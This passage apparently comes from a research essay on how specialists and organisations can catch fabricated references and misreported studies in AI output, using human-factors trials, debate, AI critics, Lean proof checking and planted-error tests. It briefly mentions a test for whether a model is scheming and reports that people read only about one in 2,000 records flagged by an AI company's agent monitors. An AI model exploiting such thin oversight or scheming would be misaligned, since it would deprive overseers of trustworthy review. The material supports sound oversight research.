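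Two other studies find larger effects, but neither gives a rate for ordinary use. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that a typical model gave in to the user's stored beliefs on 97% of 200 test items. They had searched for items that would make models do this, so the figure shows the weakness is widespread but not how often it causes trouble. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had small language models play students who learned facts from larger models. The students' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the teacher used a personal history. None of these studies tested whether real people accept more errors from a system that knows them, or whether such a system invents studies and past decisions to suit them.

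### Errors unlike human ones, and automatic checks

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make "alien mistakes", which people would rarely make and may not think to look for. In their example, an agent tests whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which gives the test away. A reviewer who never reads file names will miss this error.

In the survivor calculation, whether an error survives depends only on its chance of being caught, and fitting the field is one of several reasons reviewers might miss an error. Suppose the 100 errors include 45 odd ones, 45 fitting ones and 10 alien ones, and reviewers catch 10% of the alien ones in each round. Fitting errors make up about two-thirds of the survivors after two rounds, but after four rounds there are more alien errors than fitting ones. The argument therefore supports the hypothesis about experts only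 if fitting errors are the hardest to catch, which the trials of expert checkers did not measure.

Another objection is that developers don't always need to train on human approval. They can reward a model for writing programs that pass tests or proofs that a proof checker accepts. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, their models became more accurate, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. But incomplete checks also miss errors, as the programs trained on two easy tests showed.

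Software can easily look up whether a cited study exists, which is the most useful check on references. A developer who rewards real references could make invented ones rare, however well they fit the reviewer's field and past, and recent models already invent far fewer than those of 2023. Software has more trouble checking whether a study supports the sentence that cites it. So the specialist's summary might cite eleven real studies but misreport one in a way that agrees with what she sees in her clinic.

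## Trials of ways to improve human checking

Catching a misreported study requires reading it. Researchers have tried to make people better at this kind of check by changing the question they answer, having them commit to a view before seeing the AI's, giving them time for research, and providing help from other AI systems. Most participants were students or members of the public.

### Asking where a detail came from

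In a typical experiment on misinformation, people see an event in pictures or on video, read an account of it that contains some false details, and then take a memory test. In 1989, Lindsay and Johnson found that many people said yes to details they had merely read about when they were asked only whether each detail had been in the picture. People who had to say where they had come across each detail made far fewer of these mistakes.

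*Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern in 128 older people. Those who had read a misleading text accepted more false details than those who had read an accurate one on a yes-or-no test, but not on a source test.

This fits the source-monitoring account, because people have to retrieve more of a memory to name its source than to call it familiar. If the kidney specialist had to state on a review form where she had come across the Danish study, she might realise she had seen it only in the AI's summary. But participants in these experiments chose between sources from the same session. She would have to search twenty years of reading and conferences, and might wrongly answer Copenhagen.

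Warnings also help, even after people have read the false details. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 papers in which researchers warned people just before the memory test. They measured the harm done by misinformation as an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a correct answer among people who had not been misled by the odds among people who had. A ratio of 1 means no harm. For accepting false details, the ratio was 4.84 without a warning and 2.10 with one. If 20% of people who have read nothing misleading accept a false detail, these ratios imply that about 55% of misled people would accept it without a warning and about 34% with one.

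Blank and Launay describe this as a cut to 43% of the original effect, because 2.10 is 43% of 4.84. But a ratio of 1 means no effect, so it makes more sense to compare logarithms, which gives 47%. For memory of the true details, the ratio fell from 3.40 to 1.47, which is 43% of the original effect by their method and 31% by logarithms.

The warnings hardly affected people's answers about details that the text had not misdescribed. So they seem to have improved sensitivity rather than just making people answer "no" more often, as the warning in the overclaiming experiments may have done.

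The specificity of a warning made no reliable difference to how well it worked. Warnings worked best when researchers also explained why they had planted the false details, although only three studies tried this. A similar warning for people who check AI output might explain how language models come to produce fabricated references.

A newer review of 480 studies, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, also found that warnings reduce the effect. Spearing, Mah and colleagues, in *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect*, report that general instructions can work even if they don't say which source was wrong. Higham and colleagues (2017) consider warnings more dependable if people receive them before the false details, because people can then watch for those details. Organisations can easily give such warnings before people read AI output.

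However, the people in these experiments had seen the original event, so after a warning they could try to remember the real road sign. The specialist has no such memory to compare with the invented study, so she would still have to look the study up.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies, from 2021 and 2023, as evidence that requiring people to make an initial decision can reduce over-reliance on AI. Someone who sees the AI's answer first may look only for reasons to accept it. Writing down their own answer beforehand gives them a disagreement to explain if the AI's answer is different.

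Recording an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't prevent people from giving up a right answer for a wrong one. The dermatology physicians who saw CORA's citations had done this, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a larger effect among 68 members of the public, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether a claim about the disease was true, then questioned a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned to it. Participants kept the right answer in only 49.3% of the 140 sessions in which they began with it and the chatbot argued for the wrong one. When they were wrong and the chatbot was right, they switched in 74.7% of 83 sessions.

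Participants were therefore only a little more willing to take good advice than bad. The two rates give a d′ of about 0.65. Everyone in the trial gave their own answer before seeing the chatbot's, and they might have done even worse if they had seen the chatbot's first.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tried the same order with people who knew something about the task. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that its scores had been altered.

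The teachers caught 44% of the 26 planted errors. For a randomly chosen pair of one altered score and one sound score, they would have agreed less with the altered one about 77% of the time. They rarely revised their own scores, which limited both the harm and the good the AI could do.

On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the teachers' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points with the AI's help. However, the researcher who decided on the correct scores had also read the AI's comments, so ratings that moved towards the AI's would tend to look more accurate. Dong and colleagues also left out planted errors that people could spot only with knowledge from outside the video, which are the errors a specialist should be most useful for catching.

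In a very small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed because the critique was good, or by chance. But if reading the same critique leads people to give the same rating, a second and third reviewer add little, because they will probably miss whatever the critique missed.

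The best test would randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the AI's answer. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial in which 50 students will finish a review on their own, then either receive AI feedback or keep working unaided for the same time. The trial should show whether the feedback helps, but it can't show whether the order matters because every student will answer before any feedback is given.

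Answering first is also hard to apply to a list of references. Before reading the summary, the kidney specialist could write down the studies she expects to find. The Danish study would not be on her list, but neither would many minor studies that do exist.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well online research works for people who don't know the subject. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, evidence law, surgery or Lojban, an artificial language.

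Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. Everyone revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching online without generative AI, and then gave a final estimate.

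Participants with the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75% without doing any research. The participants did about 1,700 hours of research in total, if everyone used the full time.

After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though they moved towards it less than when it was right. Many treated a lack of contrary evidence as support. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

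That reasoning is partly sound. Suppose GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. A person's confidence should rise from 75% to 83% if they find no contradiction, and fall to 27% if they find one. Their confidence in the wrong answers would then average 60%, down from 75%. People who weigh evidence correctly should not, on average, gain confidence in wrong answers. The participants did, so they probably read too much into finding no contradiction. But GPT-4 got only 12 questions wrong, and those may have been unusually misleading.

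The guidance was also mediocre. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged only 39% of the suggested lines of research likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly worse than those without (72% against 74%), perhaps because they worked through the list instead of thinking about the answer. The remaining 39 participants showed no such difference.

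Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested, and may not hold where checking is easier, for example because the judges are experts. The participants were not experts, though a few reported some legal, medical or language experience. That experience made no reliable difference, but nobody tested how much they knew. A lawyer would know where to look up a rule of evidence and would be more likely to notice if the AI had applied the wrong one.

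Checking whether a cited study exists is also much easier than answering a question about evidence law.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

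Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts that, on questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. People did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

A person can use a model to score higher than either would alone, without judging whether any of the model's answers are right. Suppose she knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, so she scores 55% alone. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions she knows and on the rest. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest, she will score 82%. Once the model knows everything she knows, she will score no better than the model.

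The transcripts can't prove that people did this, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations. But in the other half of the experiment, where the questions were about long stories that people had no time to read in full, the number of messages made no reliable difference. The strategy could not have helped there, because people would not have known the answers beforehand.

A specialist who uses this strategy in effect stops checking wherever her own knowledge runs out. She may also mistake an invented study that seems familiar for one she knows.

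### Debates between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

Rahman and colleagues compared debates with the single chatbot described above, using 448 sessions of each. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with the single chatbot. Debate's advantage was clearest among people with mainstream views. People with sceptical views also ended up more accurate after debates, but the difference could have been due to chance.

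This trial also comes close to testing falsehoods that fit what people believe. When the single chatbot argued for a false answer that the participant already held, the participant still held it at the end in 81% of 90 sessions. Participants who had rejected the false answer came to accept it in 51% of 140 sessions. The first figure would probably have been high even without a chatbot, because those participants started out wrong.

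Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people. They chose scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, and arranged for about half the participants in each experiment to start with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single AI adviser.

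The debate group started 10 points lower, so comparing the two changes probably exaggerates the benefit. The final score of 57.6% is also only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Combining people's answers helped more. Carro and colleagues used a vote that gave confident answers more weight, and its accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in a group brought no further gain.

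Voting works less well if people tend to make the same mistake. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, because the falsehood fits all their backgrounds, the majority is right 35% of the time. A panel of three kidney specialists with similar training could therefore do worse than one of them alone on fabrications that fit their field, even if the panel did better on everything else.

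Both trials compared debate with an adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Ordinary AI systems are right more than half the time, and usually argue for their own best answer. Recchia and colleagues said they knew of no published test in which a method of this kind had helped people do better than just consulting such a system, at least with a leading model.

Their preliminary experiment, described in full in the extended version of *Confirmation Bias* (2025), made that comparison with an older model, GPT-3.5. The 192 participants questioned it about law, medicine and Lojban, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but this overall difference was not statistically reliable. GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%. The arguments did make people more accurate when GPT-3.5's own answer was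 wrong.

### Critiques and evidence

Another approach is to have an AI system point out errors for a person to consider. Jain and colleagues summarise a 2024 trial of CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques. The model outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

AI critics can find many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had removed information. But he did not count false positives or test human reviewers, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI's list of problems would help a specialist check a paper or just waste their time.

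Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ways to help people with a task much closer to catching fabrications. They asked people recruited online to judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI system, were accurate. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time. Majority votes raised this to 80.6%, but an AI fact-checker that could search the web scored 87.7%.

The researchers then used people's votes for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, and the AI's verdicts for the rest. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Combining them this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

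They also tried ten ways of giving people the AI's help on the doubtful sentences. When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy with this evidence alone reached 91.3%, which implies that people were right about 85% of the time on the doubtful sentences. A debate format did no better than leaving people unaided.

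But as people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the AI's verdicts became harmful. Specialists may start out more like the practised group, because they already know how to look things up. Some may also think evidence supports a claim better than it does, as the physicians seem to have done with CORA's citations.

Most of these trials measured only whether people reached the right verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, points out that a judge can reject a flawed answer without finding the flaw. The kidney specialist might reject the AI's summary because a dose looks odd, then approve the next draft, which corrects the dose but still includes the invented study. *FindTheFlaws* provides flawed answers in medicine, science and other subjects, with experts' notes on the errors, so researchers could use it to test whether specialists find the real problem.

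None of these trials gave specialists fabrications designed to fit their own field.

| What changed | Compared with | Result | Who checked | Specialists facing fabrications that fit their field? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the source of a detail (*Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults*) | Yes-or-no question | No measurable harm from misleading text | 128 older adults | No |
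| Warning before a memory test (Blank and Launay) | No warning | Odds ratio of 2.10 instead of 4.84 | Mostly students | No |
| Scoring first, then seeing AI comments (Dong and colleagues) | The same people's first scores | Average error of 0.73 instead of 0.87; 44% of planted errors caught | 12 people with teaching experience | No; errors needing outside knowledge left out |
| AI guidance for online research (Recchia and colleagues) | Research without guidance | 73% right, against 74% | 106 freelancers | No |
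| AI arguments for both answers (Recchia and colleagues) | No such arguments | 73% right, against 69%; overall benefit not reliable | 192 members of the public | No |
| Debate about COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | One adviser, right half the time | 70.1% right, against 60.0% | 68 members of the public | No, but participants held strong views |
| Debate about unfamiliar science (Carro and colleagues) | One adviser, right half the time | 57.6% right, against 48.8%, from a lower start | Members of the public | No |
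| Evidence without the AI's verdict (Jain and colleagues) | Unaided people on the same doubtful sentences | 91.3% right overall, against 89.3% | People recruited online | No |

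## How expert review of AI output could be arranged

Organisations have to decide how to check AI output without waiting for better trials. They can base some choices on direct evidence, where researchers have tried the method on a similar task, but have to base others on inference from memory experiments or on simple arithmetic.

### Current practice and the law

AI developers have specialists grade answers, both to train models and to test them. Doctors sign off on AI-drafted clinical notes and replies to patients. Journals and preprint sites rely on editors, moderators and reviewers, who seldom look up every reference. Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv's moderators let through 78.8% of nonexistent citations. Rejected manuscripts have 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted manuscripts, but the moderators probably reject most of the rejected ones for other faults.

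People inside AI companies read very little of the output. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work a week. People read about 50 of them, which is one in 2,000 flagged records and roughly one in a million of all records. These reviewers are looking for harmful behaviour, not invented studies. But because people read so few records, how the software selects them probably matters more than the reviewers' expertise.

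In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that provide such a system must enable its overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

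The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed it. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duty will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. A general chatbot that summarises research for a kidney specialist would probably not count as high-risk.

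Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe an asymmetric division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and the organisations that use their systems. The provider has to make it possible for checkers to be aware of the bias, but the hospital or company using the system decides how long they get for each document. The trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an organisation could make its checkers aware of the bias without finding out how many fabrications they miss.

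### Sorting claims by how to check them

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), how well oversight works depends partly on whether errors can be detected at all. A specialist who reads only a summary, however skilled, can't tell that the Danish study doesn't exist, so someone has to look it up.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can verify success and reliably agree, from "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Checking a research summary involves both, often within one sentence. An organisation could separate them and ask the specialist for a judgement only where no firmer check exists.

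| Claim | How to check it | Basis for this choice |
|---|---|---|
| The Danish study exists | Reference look-up | Direct: audits have found invented references this way |
| The specialist decided in March to leave out patients over 85 | Minutes or the original chat log | Inference from experiments on altered answers |
| The patient has diabetes | Earlier entries in the patient's file | Inference from errors in AI scribes' notes |
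| The percentages match the counts | Recalculation | Arithmetic |
| The theorem follows from its assumptions | Proof checker | Direct, for mathematics and some software |
| The study supports the sentence that cites it | A specialist reads the study | Partly direct: seeing sources helped people who were not specialists |
| The findings apply to frail patients in this clinic | The specialist's judgement | Inference: no record can settle it |

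Reference look-ups produce false alarms because databases lack some real works. Zhao's team still had no match for 1.54% of references before it turned to Google Scholar. It estimated that 0.27% of references in recent biomedical papers were fabricated. At that rate, only about one in six of the unmatched references would be fabricated, so a person would have to examine them before accusing an author.

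In the Google Scholar search, the team accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so an invented study could pass once enough authors had copied the reference. The method checked only titles, so it would also pass a real title with the wrong journal or authors.

The specialist should also check claims about her own past against a record. She should open the March minutes instead of asking herself whether the decision sounds like hers. Nobody has tested this on reviewers, but people in the experiments often failed to notice that someone had altered their answers, and a record would have shown them the change. The record has to be the original, because an AI assistant's summary of an old conversation may contain the same fabrication as the draft.

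Software can compare many other details with their sources. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system for writing damage reports on medical devices. The system compares dates, identifiers and numbers exactly, scores free text on how closely its meaning matches the source, and passes unresolved cases to a person. It detected over 83% of invented dates, identifiers and numbers, and 72% of invented statements. Similarity scores may be least useful against fabrications that fit the checker's field and past, since a sentence that reverses a result can still closely resemble the original.

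### Machine-checked proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with some code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Xena's mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

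None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. That alone is weak evidence for machine checking, because all three withdrawals came from one error and more than half of all the manuscripts had no Lean code. A better reason to trust the method is that Lean checks each step by fixed rules, so it won't accept a wrong sign just because the result looks plausible. Lean has had a bug in its own core, but such bugs don't depend on what a reader finds familiar.

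An expert still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The blog post gives a short Lean version that looks right at first glance but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone who knows the theorem might read "positive" into the Lean version without noticing that it is missing, though according to the post, any mathematician competent in Lean would spot the mistake.

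That mistake would do little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper could easily assume that it does.

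Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this can take a lot of work. For example, the statement of another machine-checked result, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November, the Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

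The work required is no longer a strong reason to skip machine checking in mathematics. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) gives an old rule of thumb that it takes 40 hours to put one textbook page into a form a machine can check. It estimates that a 166-page proof from OpenAI, at 20 times that effort per page, would have taken people 132,800 hours. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Medicine has far fewer claims that anyone could put in this form.

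### What stays with the specialist

The specialist still has to decide whether a study is relevant and whether it supports what the summary says. Jain's trial gives some direct evidence for showing her the passage without an AI verdict, although its participants were not specialists and the benefit faded with practice. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure, in which checkers work out the answer independently, recalculate quantities and quote the evidence wherever the AI's version differs. That would make it harder to approve a sentence just because it sounds right, but this is an inference.

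Suppose a summary cites 40 studies and a clinician has time to read 10. If she reads the ones that seem odd, she is likely to skip a misreported study that agrees with what she sees in her clinic. Picking 10 at random would give her a 25% chance of including it. Han and Dunning's work on confidence suggests that her doubts are a poor guide to her errors, so she could first read the studies where an error in the summary would do the most harm, then choose the rest at random.

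She also has to judge what the studies show together. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a conclusion can be overconfident even when every finding behind it is right, because the findings share assumptions. If five of the eleven studies in her summary used the same registry, they would share its faults. Looking up the references would turn up no problem with any of the five, but a kidney specialist might well know that they drew on the same patients.

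### What each layer leaves

Suppose an AI system produces 100 fabrications. Half cite works that do not exist, and half misreport real ones. A look-up catches 95% of the nonexistent works. Two specialists each catch 60% of each kind, and the organisation removes anything either specialist flags.

| Checks | Nonexistent works left | Misreported works left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 20 | 20 | 40 |
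| Two specialists whose misses are independent | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Two specialists who miss the same ones | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Look-up alone | 2.5 | 50 | 52.5 |
| Look-up and two independent specialists | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 |
| Look-up and two specialists who miss the same ones | 1 | 20 | 21 |

The look-up catches 95% of invented references, but it can't detect misreported studies, so on its own it misses more fabrications than one specialist does. Once an organisation has a look-up, nearly all the remaining fabrications misreport real studies. Its specialists should then spend their time checking the studies themselves instead of the reference list.

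Real pairs of specialists probably fall between the two extremes. If each misses a share m of the fabrications, and their misses have a correlation of φ, the share that both miss is

m² + φ × m(1 − m)

With m = 0.4 and φ = 0.5, two specialists leave 28 of the 100.

### Adding a checker from outside the field

An outsider could be worth adding even if they catch fewer fabrications than a second specialist would. If an outsider catches only 40%, but their misses are independent of the first specialist's, they would miss 60% of the 40 fabrications the first specialist missed. That leaves 24 of the 100 undetected, compared with 28 for the two specialists. In this example, an independent outsider who catches more than 30% would do better than the second specialist.

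No trial has compared a specialist and an outsider with two specialists. The outsider's misses may not be independent of the specialist's, because some misreported results are hard for anyone to find. Outsiders may also flag more true claims. If the specialist wrongly flags 10% of true claims and the outsider 30%, and their mistakes are independent, together they will flag 37%, and someone has to deal with each one. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice much better than beginners, so replacing the specialist with an outsider would be much riskier than adding an outsider.

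The outsider could take the work that needs care more than knowledge, such as opening each cited study and comparing its numbers with the summary. A tax lawyer with no memory of Copenhagen to reassure him would have to check the studies. The outsider and the specialist should work separately at first, as Article 14 will require of people who confirm a biometric match. Otherwise, the outsider may defer to the specialist's approval. Motive may matter as much as background, since the lawyers who found the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion worked for the other side.

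### Planted errors as a running test

Airports already use software to test baggage screeners by adding stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of 1–4% of passengers' bags and recording whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who found more planted images were also better at finding real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them. A score one standard deviation higher on the planted images was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. This is direct evidence that planted errors can measure real performance, but it covers only X-ray screening.

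It takes many planted errors to compare individuals. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That is enough to compare groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone. If r is the reliability of a test, then a test k times as long has a reliability of

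k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If a specialist's score on 100 planted errors has a reliability of 0.7, a score on 20 would have a reliability of only about 0.32, and reaching 0.8 would take about 170. A specialist who checks 50 claims a day, 3% of them planted errors, would need 67 working days to see 100. A five-day week would include only seven or eight, which is too few for a manager to conclude much from a bad week.

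The airport's data also didn't include false alarms, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity or criterion. A review team should include claims it has already verified as true, so that it can count false alarms and calculate both measures.

| Specialist's results | True claims accepted | Planted fabrications accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In January | 85% | 30% | 1.56 | −0.26 |
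| In July, if she has become more lenient | 94% | 50% | 1.55 | −0.78 |
| In July, if she has become worse at telling them apart | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 |

She misses half the planted fabrications in both Julys, but a stricter standard would help her much more in the case shown in the middle row than in the one shown in the bottom row.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones. Airport screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the smuggled items, and in an earlier study they judged about a third of planted images unrealistic. An obviously implausible reference would similarly inflate a specialist's score. Some planted errors should therefore fit her field, and a few could concern her own past decisions. She should learn of each one immediately, as the screeners do, so that she does not go on believing it. The software must remove every planted error before anyone uses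 the document.

People are more likely to miss rare things, so planted errors may also keep checkers alert as look-ups and better models remove the real ones. But Buser and colleagues warn that baggage screeners who meet threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the software shows that it contains no planted item. Giving two specialists the same planted errors would also show how often both miss the same ones, which an organisation needs to know before paying for the second specialist.

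*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests also recording the real defects that people find after review, how serious they are and how long they took to find. This could reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, but it would still miss any fabrication that everyone continues to believe.

### Cost and fatigue

Looking up a study takes little of the specialist's time, but reading it takes longer. At 15 minutes per study, she would need 10 hours to check the 40 studies in a summary, and a second checker would bring the total to 20. An organisation may reasonably decide that a background briefing needs only a look-up and a few random checks, while a drug guideline needs two people to read every source.

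Checkers may perform worse in long sessions. The European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, though little is known about how their performance changes over a session, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted items after ten minutes, and their performance then declined faster as the shift went on.

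Reading a paper is a different task, so the 20-minute limit may not suit specialists. An organisation could plant errors to find out when a particular specialist starts to miss more of them. Pistillo and colleagues warn that large volumes of AI output push reviewers towards approving work without really checking it, or towards handing the review to other AI systems. An organisation could avoid some of this by deciding how long a proper check takes and limiting how much AI output it sends to each specialist.
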